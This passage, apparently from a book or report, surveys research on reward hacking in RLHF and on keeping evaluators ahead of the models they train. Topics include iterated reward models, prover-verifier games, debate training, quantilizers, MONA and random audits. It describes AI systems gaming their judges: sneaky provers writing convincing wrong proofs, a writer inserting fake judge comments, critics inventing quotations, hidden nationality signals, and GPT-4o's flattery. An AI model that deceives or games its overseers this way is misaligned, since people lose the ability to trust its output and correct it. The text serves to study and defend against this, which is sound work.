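Early work on RLHF ran into this problem. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared one- to two-second video clips, and a reward predictor (an early reward model) learned from their choices. People kept making new comparisons as the programs' behaviour changed.

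The researchers also tested a version in which all the comparisons came from the beginning of training, and it performed poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The predictor had captured only part of the goal because the early clips didn't cover what the program did later. In this test a computer supplied the labels from the game's true score, so human error can't explain the failure.

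Christiano and colleagues asked for labels less often as training went on. The rate halved each time the number of training steps doubled, which gives as many labels between steps 1,000 and 2,000 as between steps 2,000 and 4,000. This was a compromise between having a good predictor early on and continuing to adapt it.

Anthropic later used the same approach for chatbots. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes updating the reward models and chatbots about once a week. Crowdworkers compared answers from the latest chatbots, and the researchers trained new reward models on both the new and old comparisons. The researchers thought the earlier reward models had been unreliable at high scores because their training data included too few good answers.

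To check that the benefit didn't just come from having more data, two chatbots were trained on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only answers from early models. The other used an even mixture of early answers, answers selected by a reward model, and answers from the weekly updated chatbots. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second chatbot.

The updated reward model's agreement with people still fell, from 74% of comparisons between early answers to 70% for the selected answers and 67% for those from the updated chatbots. As answers improve, the differences between them become subtler, so a reward model can get better and still make more mistakes.

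Bai and colleagues also estimated how long a frozen reward model stays reliable. They trained separate reward models on two halves of their data, used one to train a language model, and checked its scores against the other's. The two agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave higher scores. That is over a hundred times as many attempts as it took to half-fool Wang's weakest judges, but the two studies used different measures. Two reward models built from the same kind of data can also share errors that this check would miss.

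*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that Meta also repeated RLHF about once a week for Llama 2. The main drawback was the human labour it required. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the procedure effective but expensive and time-consuming.

### How complete the resets are

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes repeated retraining as widespread in industry and tests how much it helps. The researchers ran four rounds with small models, using a larger reward model in place of human raters. In the first round, true quality collapsed once the model had moved about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, quality stayed above its starting level even at such distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained with every method they tried.

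Keeping all the old comparisons worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample of fixed size. Starting each round from the original language model was the most reliable choice. A model carried over from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a better reward model. A full reset may therefore require undoing the searcher's progress as well as repairing the gatekeeper.

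Retraining can also fail to remove the flaw that a search has found. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes retraining a reward model on the bad habits that had appeared during training for counselling and creative writing. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on a standard test (78.6% against 78.5%) and did not prevent reward hacking. Adding separate penalties for the habits and revising those penalties during training worked better.

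Researchers have also applied continual updates to video generators. *CoRe* (2026) describes a reward model that its developers keep refitting on the generator's newest samples, because the generator learns to exploit a fixed reward model. Still, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, call existing defences against reward hacking "largely static".

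### Retraining a verifier against its attackers

The most detailed evidence on how updates change the length of a search comes from OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). A large language model, the prover, wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and a small one, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be correct.

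In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions, including ones from earlier rounds. They then froze it and trained the prover in two roles. The "helpful" prover was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and the "sneaky" prover for incorrect ones. The sneaky prover's solutions that fooled the verifier went into the next verifier's training data, so the same trick was less likely to work again.

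Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions. It shared a model with the helpful prover, which might have slowed it down, so the researchers also trained separate attackers with three reward schemes. For two of these, an attack counted as successful when 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and the verifier scored the wrong ones as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third scheme rewarded only a high verifier score, and an attack counted as successful when fewer than 20% of solutions were correct.

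The results depended heavily on the verifier's size, measured by the computing used for its initial training. Rounds count from zero.

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Training became unstable and the solutions degenerated |
| 1/1,000 | Two of the three attacks kept finding exploits until round 4 |
| 1/100 | No attack found an exploit after round 0 within 8,000 steps |
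| Equal | The verifier did not become more robust in later rounds |

In the update model, retraining both reset h and lengthened H, so an owner in this position could update less often over time. The largest verifier's failure is surprising because larger verifiers were otherwise harder to exploit. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a similar model, but acknowledge that poorly tuned settings could also explain the failure.

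H did not always grow. With one of the alternative reward schemes, the sneaky prover needed fewer steps in round 3 than in round 1, and the number did not start rising until round 5. The helpful and sneaky solutions soon took on different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style and learned little about correctness. The same could happen whenever the bad examples in an update all look alike.

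### What people could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether solutions that were easier for a small model to check were easier for people. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution and collected nearly 16,000 verdicts. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, worked for at most four hours and never learned which verdicts were right.

The first comparison used a prover rewarded only for correct answers. It became much better at mathematics, but people became slower and less accurate at judging its solutions. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the heavily optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. The decline was steepest on problems the model couldn't solve reliably, where checking matters most.

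This training didn't reward the prover for convincing anyone. Its solutions grew longer, often working through a problem in several ways, so a person with 45 seconds had less time for each line. They eventually became mostly unintelligible. The human errors include rejections of correct solutions, so they don't give a false acceptance rate or a fooled fraction. They do show that human checking can become less accurate even when the search isn't optimized to fool people.

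Training with the verifier avoided this. Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately, and by the end they did as well as on the original model's. But the prover's own accuracy improved only about half as much as when it was trained for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes avoiding this loss by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check.

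The sneaky solutions had the opposite effect. People recognized most of them but became less accurate in later rounds. As the verifier learned to catch obvious mistakes, the prover switched to subtler ones, such as a single wrong equation in an otherwise sound solution. Updating an automatic check could therefore make the cases that reach human reviewers harder.

That last result is tentative because it comes from a pilot study with only ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. Kirchner and colleagues warn that practice or fatigue may have affected the results. The whole experiment used easy mathematics problems with known answers, so the researchers knew exactly what each new verifier needed to learn.

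### A judge that adapts without human labels

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, August 2026) tries to update a judge on tasks that have no known answers. It trains three models in turn. A challenger learns to write tasks that the solver does badly on, the solver learns to get high scores on them, and the judge that gives the scores then learns from new pairs of answers. The judge stays frozen for only 15 of the solver's training steps at a time.

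Chu and colleagues label each pair of answers according to how the models produced them, because the judge would reinforce its own mistakes if it chose the better answer itself. They assume that the solver's answer is better than the challenger's, because only the solver has practised answering. They also assume that an answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks is better than one written in a single attempt.

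A version with a frozen judge kept up for three rounds and then levelled off, while the full version improved through all ten.

| Average benchmark score | Before training | Frozen judge | Updated judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with checkable answers | 44.9 | 52.7 | 54.4 |
| Open-ended tasks | 9.6 | 16.4 | 20.8 |

Training with the frozen judge still achieved about 80% of the gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones, so updating the judge mattered more on open-ended tasks. Chu and colleagues stopped training once average scores began to drop, so we can't tell from this comparison how much harm a frozen judge would eventually have done.

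The assumptions behind the labels did not always hold. Claude Opus 4.8, used as an outside judge, preferred the answers built from subtasks in only 21% of the first round's pairs, ignoring ties. That share passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70–80%. The solver's answers beat the challenger's 88% of the time at first but only about 66% later, as the tasks got harder, so the two kinds of label partly compensated for each other.

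AI judges also score the open-ended benchmarks, so a solver that had learned to get high scores from AI judges in general would look better than it was. The study did not measure how often its judge accepted bad answers. The study is therefore good evidence that updating a judge can prolong improvement, but much weaker evidence that the updated judge is hard to fool.

### Whether the evaluator has to keep pace

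Some AI safety researchers argue that an evaluator must improve at least as fast as the system it evaluates, because a sufficiently capable system can fool any fixed evaluator. People can't keep getting better at judging indefinitely, so a system that keeps improving will eventually overtake them. Even a short lead could be dangerous if the system used it to avoid later correction. On this view, developers should automate the evaluator, train it alongside the system, and give it extra help to stay ahead.

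The prover-verifier results support part of this argument, since early verifiers failed and retrained ones lasted longer. But the verifier that held up after the first round was a hundredth of the prover's size, so an evaluator doesn't need to be more capable overall. Better information, in this case the correct answers, can make up for less ability. It is unknown whether that verifier would have lasted more than 8,000 steps or withstood other kinds of attack.

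*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a system and its evaluator, when trained together, may settle into a form of reward hacking that is harder to see. It also concludes that developers still need outside data on human preferences. *J-Zero* collects no new human data, but it doesn't clearly contradict this conclusion, because its judge started out as an existing reward model that had already been trained on preference data.

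### Why people are harder to update

Retraining restored Lowd and Meek's spam filters almost completely, but phishing training at UC San Diego Health barely changed how often employees clicked. A developer can give a model thousands of new examples overnight and test whether it has learned from them, while people need time to learn and then forget some of what they learned.

Replacing the reviewers may not help much either. New reviewers are less tired and may not share a previous reviewer's quirks, but they have the same limited time and tend to look for the same signs of quality. The evaluators in Wen's study were in effect new reviewers, because the search had never used their judgments, yet they still accepted more wrong answers from the model after RLHF.

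This limits what frequent updates to a reward model can achieve. New human labels bring the reward model closer to the raters' judgment, including their mistakes. In one of Wen's set-ups, the evaluators' fooled fraction was 0.41. A reward model that learned to copy those evaluators' verdicts perfectly would have the same fooled fraction, and more frequent updates from their verdicts would not lower it as long as the language model kept writing the same kind of answers.

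Updating the gatekeeper also requires somebody to notice what has gone wrong. If a developer retrains every week but a new trick goes unnoticed for four weeks, the update interval for that trick is about five weeks. With a half-life of one week, the average fooled fraction is then 72%, compared with 28% for a one-week interval.

An auditor may have to check many accepted answers to notice a trick that gets past the gatekeeper. If 1% of accepted answers use the trick and a careful auditor recognizes it half the time, each audited answer has a 0.5% chance of exposing it. The auditor would need to check 139 answers for an even chance of finding the trick, and 598 for a 95% chance. If the auditor can't recognize the trick, checking more answers won't help.

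Beigi and colleagues try to automate this step. They train one model to find weaknesses in a frozen reward model, and another to detect answers that exploit those weaknesses, using the reward model's internal activity. This could catch exploits that look fine to a reader, provided they resemble the ones the first model found. The method with evolving penalties, by contrast, can act only after bad patterns have appeared in the model's answers.

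Even when people notice a problem, the labels they are collecting may not help fix it. Some of Bai's early chatbots responded to almost any sensitive question by recommending therapy or other professional help, which the team could see made them less useful. But in the conversations about harmful requests, crowdworkers had been choosing the more harmful of two answers, so more labels of the same kind would have shown what to avoid without showing what a good reply looked like. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help, and planned to ask crowdworkers for the best answer in future.

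## Limiting the search and helping the judge

A developer who can't update a gatekeeper fast enough can restrict the search instead, for example by ending training early. The developer can also help the gatekeeper by showing it criticism of each answer or having someone recheck some of the answers it accepts.

### Early stopping and KL penalties

The simplest restriction is to stop training before the judge's errors do much harm. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality rose and then fell, so stopping near the peak would have preserved the gain.

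A KL penalty restrains the model throughout training. The algorithm maximizes the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, and the developer chooses β. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. An extra point of score raises an answer's probability relative to the others by a factor of 1.65 if β is 2 and 7.4 if β is 0.5, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

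The penalty had no advantage over early stopping in Gao's experiments. At any given distance from the starting model, it raised the reward model's score but left true quality unchanged. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Later work has found that strong penalties also block useful learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a model that learned to exploit the grader in 49.8% of its answers to coding tasks. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the exploit, but accuracy stayed within three points of the untrained model's. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports that stopping training when a detector found signs of reward hacking worked better than a KL penalty, because the penalty also limited useful learning. GPT-4 judged the answers in that comparison, so the result reflects the preferences of another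 AI judge.

A penalty can preserve an exploit that training would have removed. In one set-up in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty happened to make cheating less common. A strong penalty cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. The penalty holds the model to its original mix of honest and dishonest ways to pass, so it helps only if training would have made that mix worse.

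Even a well-chosen penalty may fail if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing an answer that the reward model overrates by 1,000 points. Raising that chance to 1% increases the average score by ten points but adds only about 0.08 nats of KL divergence, less than half as much as picking the better of two drafts.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If the errors have heavy tails, like the Bing test results, a model can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from the original model, yet be no better than the original. If the errors have light tails and are unrelated to quality, weakening the penalty can raise quality without limit.

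The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails. A search for text that one of them overrated found only very improbable sequences. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have required 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03 points. But the researchers doubt that real errors are unrelated to quality, and they warn that future rewards could have heavier tails.

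### Finding the stopping point without true labels

The reward model's score keeps rising after quality has peaked, so a developer needs other evidence to decide when to stop. Checking answers by hand works but takes a lot of labour. If accuracy is about 75%, telling a drop of two percentage points from chance takes roughly 3,750 checked answers from each version of the model. At two minutes per answer, that is about 125 hours of work per version.

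Copying the stopping point from an earlier run is unreliable. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) analysed 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and recorded the first step at which at least half of the model's programs cheated. This step varied between training recipes and between repeated runs of the same recipe. Models that cheated more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach that step.

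The researchers then built a simulator of how cheating spreads and fitted it to ten runs of a small model. They used it to predict the median step at which cheating would take over in a larger model. The predictions were off by 11%, compared with 24% for estimates from five real runs of the larger model. When they used the simulator to choose the order of the training problems, they could train about twice as long before cheating took over.

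This method needs a detector that recognizes cheating in the earlier runs, so it can't predict the spread of errors nobody has recognized, such as the plausible wrong answers that fooled the evaluators in Wen's study.

There may also be no safe amount of search. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examined best-of-n sampling with reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 examples. Overoptimization was usually worse with less data or noisier labels. In some cases true quality fell as soon as sampling increased beyond one answer, so keeping the first answer would have been best.

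The KL budget that Aouad and colleagues suggest needs no labels beyond the original comparisons, but it shrinks if few possible answers are relevant to a given prompt. If only 1% are relevant, the budget for 300,000 comparisons falls from 12.6 nats to about 8. A developer would have to guess the relevant share for a real dataset.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which limits the search and comes with a guarantee. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the proposal, which Taylor presented in 2016. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their original probabilities.

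If q is 0.01, the quantilizer chooses only from the top-scoring actions that together have a 1% probability under the trusted distribution. Each of these actions becomes 100 times as likely as before, and all others are ruled out. The expected harm is therefore at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution, or 1/q times in general. If the person would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer would cause one at most once in 10,000. It reaches that limit only if every disastrous action scores in the top 1%. If disasters are unrelated to the score, the risk stays at one in a million.

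Best-of-n sampling provides a similar guarantee because it multiplies any answer's probability by at most n. Choosing the best of 100 drafts therefore raises expected harm by a factor of at most 100. Reinforcement learning has no such limit unless the developer adds one.

The guarantee is useful only for rare harms. If 30% of a model's ordinary answers are wrong, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could give wrong answers every time without violating the guarantee. The guarantee would therefore offer little protection against plausible mistakes like those that fooled people in Wen's study.

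The quantilizer's limit on harm also weakens over a series of decisions. If a quantilizer makes ten choices separately, each from the top 1%, a harmful sequence of ten actions could become up to 100^10 times as likely. Taylor found that standard quantilizers do badly in repeated games, and also when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

Someone also has to supply the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises this objection and adds that lowering q may seem to improve performance until the system suddenly fails. *when to use quantilization* gives a reason to trust human behaviour as a starting point. People writing a reward may forget to penalize some failures, but they shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make themselves. That argument is weaker for actions people have never had the chance to take.

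### Rewarding foresight instead of results

When a task has several steps, an early step can make a later check easier to pass. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) use MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) to try to remove the incentive for such steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each step to increase the total reward from that step and all later ones. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for three steps, training adjusts the first step to increase r₁ + r₂ + r₃. MONA adjusts it to increase r₁ + A₁, where A₁ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer in advance.

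Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks, using the same rewards as for ordinary training.

- In the programming task, a model first wrote test cases and then a program, and its reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. MONA produced lower scores on these tests but better programs, as measured by a separate set of tests.
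- In the loan task, a model had to remove an applicant's nationality from an application, then use the edited version to decide whether to approve the loan. The correct decision always matched nationality, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality had no effect on how well the model did.
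- In a simple grid game, a program earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and the game ended when a camera saw the box fall in. Ordinary training found that blocking the camera with one box allowed the program to score with both. MONA did not learn this trick.

The approval has to be based on a prediction. When the researchers instead based it on what happened after a frozen model completed the loan task, the hidden signals returned, because the first model learned to influence the frozen one.

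MONA's drawback is that the model can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move in the board game Go, played by the program AlphaGo, that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. In the loan task, MONA scored about as high as possible without using nationality, but lower than ordinary training did. The researchers prove that MONA would lose nothing if the overseer's foresight were perfect. If the overseer instead correctly predicts how well an expert would do from each point onwards, MONA does at least as well as that expert.

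MONA doesn't help when a single step is enough to fool the judge. In the programming task, for example, the model could still have written a program that listed the expected outputs. Wang's AI judges scored one answer at a time, so MONA would not have changed how fast they failed. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025. They saw it as preparation for models whose plans people can't evaluate.

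### Paying a critic to find faults

Debate is meant to help the judge with single answers too. One model writes an answer, another criticizes it, and the judge sees both before deciding. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward.

A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model was trained on competition-style mathematics problems. Its frozen judge, Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of them itself. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

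The judge voted eight times on each answer. The writer's reward was the share of votes to accept it, and the critic received the remaining share. The same model learned to be both writer and critic.

| Training | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Frozen judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Frozen judge with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers as the reward | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. But peak accuracy rose by only two points, and the comparison used three runs without the critic, four with it and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis overstates how certain the gain is, because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

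The researchers consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak with the critic but fell as training continued without one. A developer without true labels can't tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is safer than one that requires stopping training at the right time.

The researchers measured the judge's accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts no better than chance. Without the critic, the coefficient fell steadily while the judge's approval rose. Adding the critic kept the coefficient stable for much longer. Because the coefficient combines wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections, it doesn't give the fraction of cases in which the judge was fooled.

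Without the critic, the writer's tricks were often blatant. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. The judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The writer did not develop these tricks when the critic was present, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

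Kenton and colleagues also made the judge easier to exploit by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. One round of criticism helped, and letting the writer respond to the critic helped more. With that extra round, accuracy under the weakened judge was almost the same as under the normal judge with a critic.

When arguing to the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the writer's answer or falsely claimed that the writer had misread the problem. In the main experiment, some critics had instructions to confirm correct answers but learned to attack them anyway, because attacking earned more reward.

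A critic can also exploit the judge directly. In early trials without a word limit, the critic's replies grew longer and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long replies. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain subtle errors. The researchers think that critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They cite another recent experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training raised accuracy while the critic learned to fool the judge with false objections.

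Other forms of help did not work. When the judge had to choose between two answers, the writer exploited it faster, because the judge preferred answers for reasons other than correctness. Making the writer number its steps lowered peak accuracy, and accuracy then declined faster. Debates with a frozen critic did no better than no critic, so the critic probably has to keep learning along with the writer.

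It also seems easier to attack an answer than to convince a judge of the truth. The critic learned to tell right answers from wrong ones when the researchers trained it with true labels, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Debate may therefore work less well where there is no answer key and misleading arguments are harder to expose than in mathematics.

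### People who review with AI assistance

AI assistance can improve human judgement, but the form of the assistance matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individuals were right 75.1% of the time, a majority vote 80.6%, and an AI checker that could search the web 87.7%.

People correctly judged 71.3% of the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, while the AI correctly judged 60.5%. Giving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could see the search results and quotations the AI had found, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, which implies that they judged roughly 85% of those 280 sentences correctly.

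Showing people the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence worked less well because they relied on the AI too much. As people gained practice, the evidence alone stopped helping, and assistance that suggested a verdict made them less accurate.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found much smaller benefits with harder and more varied questions. Their 1,886 items included science questions, long documents and conversations in which someone might be lying. Across all sets but one, which the AI had almost mastered, GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right and a majority vote of people got 49.9%. Combining the two raised accuracy only to 69.3%.

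People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items. Knowing exactly when to trust the people would have raised accuracy to 77.8%, but the combination achieved less than a twentieth of that gain. The AI was often as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was a poor guide to which items people should check.

On the items where the AI was least confident, showing people its two most likely answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the AI alone. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the AI's suggestions were correct but by only 5.3 points when they were wrong, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. People had mostly learned to accept good suggestions, which is little help to a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

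Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into parts and giving people the parts the AI was unsure about. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages but did not improve it on the three sets of deception tasks. The researchers suspect the parts covered what the speakers were discussing but not whether someone was being deceptive.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two more attempts to help people judge an AI that is usually right. In one, some participants had to consider the AI's arguments for both possible answers before questioning it freely. In the other, people researched GPT-4's claims online, and some received guidance from GPT-4 on how to check them. The researchers concluded that giving such judges meaningful help is difficult.

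These studies measured how well people judge ordinary AI output, and none optimized answers against the assisted reviewers. Such a search could find answers that mislead both the reviewer and the assistant. That risk is higher if the assistant resembles the model under review, since Zhou found that wrong answers which fooled one AI judge often fooled others.

### Random audits

An owner who can't afford a careful check of every item can carefully check a random sample. Suppose the owner audits a share a of accepted items, and the audit always recognizes a bad one. The probability that n bad items all escape is

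(1 − a)^n

If 5% of items are audited at random, the chance that 50 bad items all escape is 0.95^50, or about 8%. The same formula applies to repeated phishing, where repetition helps the attacker. Here it helps the defender, because a searcher who needs many bad items to pass will probably lose at least one to an audit. A searcher who needs only one will still escape 95% of the time.

The calculation depends on the auditor recognizing what the first check missed. If a fraction a of items is audited, and the auditor recognizes each bad item in the audit with probability s, independently of the others, the chance that all n bad items escape is (1 − a·s)^n. The table assumes that 5% of items are audited.

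| Chance of recognizing an audited bad item | Chance that all 50 escape | Bad items needed for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 59 |
| 50% | 28% | 119 |
| 35% | 41% | 170 |
| 10% | 78% | 598 |
| 0% | 100% | No number is enough |

The 35% row matches one group of evaluators in Wen's study, who rejected about that share of the trained model's wrong answers. An auditor therefore needs some advantage besides being new to the work, and more time, the original sources or a way to run the full set of tests could help.

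An audit is less reliable when the bad items share a trick. Suppose the auditor has a 50% chance of never recognizing the trick and a 50% chance of always recognizing it. The chance that all 50 items escape is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.08, or 54%, compared with 28% if the auditor's errors were independent. A search tends to produce many items with the same trick, so the higher figure is probably closer to the owner's actual risk.

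Audits can be quick enough to reveal a failing AI judge, provided someone pauses training to do them. A 5% audit of the roughly 1,200 answers it took to half-fool Wang's weakest judges would cover 60 of them, enough to estimate the share of bad answers to within about 13 percentage points. That would show a collapse but not the two-point drop that might mark the best time to stop.

An owner who knows where the first check is weak can use audits more efficiently. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) models human feedback that is biased only in certain cases. If these make up 1% of all cases, only one random check in 100 will land on one on average, while a reviewer who can identify them can check them directly. The argument is theoretical, and a reviewer often won't know where the bias lies. Auditing only the suspected cases would leave the others unchecked, so some random checks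 are worth keeping.

The effect of an audit also depends on how the owner uses the results. If a failed audit only leads to a pause or an investigation, the training algorithm gets no direct reward for passing it. If failures lower the training reward, the penalty has to be large. With a 5% audit, 19 bad answers escape for every one that fails, so the penalty must exceed 19 times the reward for passing to give cheating a negative expected reward. If the auditor recognizes only half of the bad items, the penalty must exceed 39 times the reward.

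A penalty based on the audit also lets the search optimize against the audit. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to using weak antibiotics, which leave the resistant bacteria alive. The answers that remain may be the ones the auditor can't recognize. Keeping the audit results out of training avoids this, for the same reason that a test stays useful longer when its owner reveals less about each verdict.

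## How far the evidence applies to human approval of AI systems

Spammers, advertisers and small training runs have all got past fixed checks, but none of them tested whether people can steer much more capable AI systems by approving or rejecting what those systems do. The argument from the earlier cases to that question has five steps:

1. People's judgement contains stable errors, so certain bad outputs reliably look good to them.
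2. Training searches over possible outputs and makes high-scoring ones more common.
3. The score is human approval, or a model's prediction of it.
4. The search therefore finds outputs that exploit the errors, and makes them more common.
5. Outputs that fool the score also fool the people it stands in for.

The best evidence for the first step comes from phishing, where one email about vacation policy fooled 31% of its recipients. Upworthy's headlines are weaker evidence, because a click may not be a mistake. The second step describes how reinforcement learning works.

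The third is only partly true of commercial models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety and user approval among the things the company considers when it chooses reward signals.

Evidence from spam filters and AI judges supports the fourth step, because researchers could count the attempts a search needed. The fifth step has much less evidence, mainly from Wen's evaluators and Dezfouli's games. Evidence from CAPTCHAs supports none of the five steps, because CAPTCHA failures involve no human misjudgement.

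### When training favours an error over the truth

People also approve correct answers, so training favours a misleading answer only when it scores better than the alternatives the model can find. The fourth step leaves this condition unstated.

Suppose people approve 90% of right answers, 70% of polished wrong ones and 20% of crude wrong ones, and a reward model scores each answer by its chance of approval. With a KL penalty of β = 0.25, ideal training multiplies the probabilities of the three kinds by about 37, 16 and 2 before rescaling them to sum to 1.

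On an easier task, the model starts with 30% right answers, 60% crude wrong ones and 10% polished wrong ones. On a harder task, it never finds a right answer, but its wrong answers have the same 6-to-1 ratio of crude to polished.

| | Easier task: before | Easier task: after | Harder task: before | Harder task: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that are wrong | 70% | 21% | 100% | 100% |
| False acceptance rate | 27% | 48% | 27% | 48% |
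| Answers both wrong and accepted | 19% | 10% | 27% | 48% |

Although the fooled fraction is 0.28 on both tasks, people accept about half as many wrong answers as before on the easier task and nearly twice as many on the harder one. As with Wen's evaluators, the harm depends on whether training can also produce right answers.

The model must also produce the misleading answer in the first place. If it does so once in a million answers, a run that samples 10,000 answers has only a 1% chance of including one, while a run that samples ten million will almost certainly include one. Training can reach the misleading answer sooner if people sometimes approve milder versions too, because each version makes the next more likely.

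Researchers have mostly made qualitative arguments about these pressures. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common. Such measurements could test the fourth step directly in the models people worry about.

### How a developer differs from a spammer

A training run gets much more feedback than most spammers do. Storm's operators seem to have sent nine small test mailings over most of a year, while one of Bai's training runs received at least 150,000 scores. A frozen reward model also keeps scoring a trick the same way however often it appears, whereas people can become suspicious.

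AI systems are usually trained against a learned model of the human rater. When a system exploits errors that only this model makes, people can notice, as Stiennon's labellers did when they rejected summaries the model had scored highly. Exploiting errors that the model shares with people is more dangerous, and a more accurate model shares more of them.

Developers have advantages that the owner of a spam filter lacks. They run the training themselves, so they can inspect any attempt, pause, or return to an earlier version of the model. Spammers want their messages to get through whether or not anybody benefits, whereas most of a model's outputs are ordinary attempts at a task, and approval starts out as a fairly good guide to their quality. For much of mathematics and programming, developers can also use correct answers or tests instead of approval.

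These advantages shrink on tasks that nobody can check. A developer can stop training at any time, but has difficulty knowing when to stop without true labels. Developers also want people to like their models, so they don't always want what a gatekeeper's owner wants.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this eagerness to please "sycophancy".

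OpenAI thinks that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In an early statement quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

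User approval was also a poor guide to whether the update was ready. The small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response.

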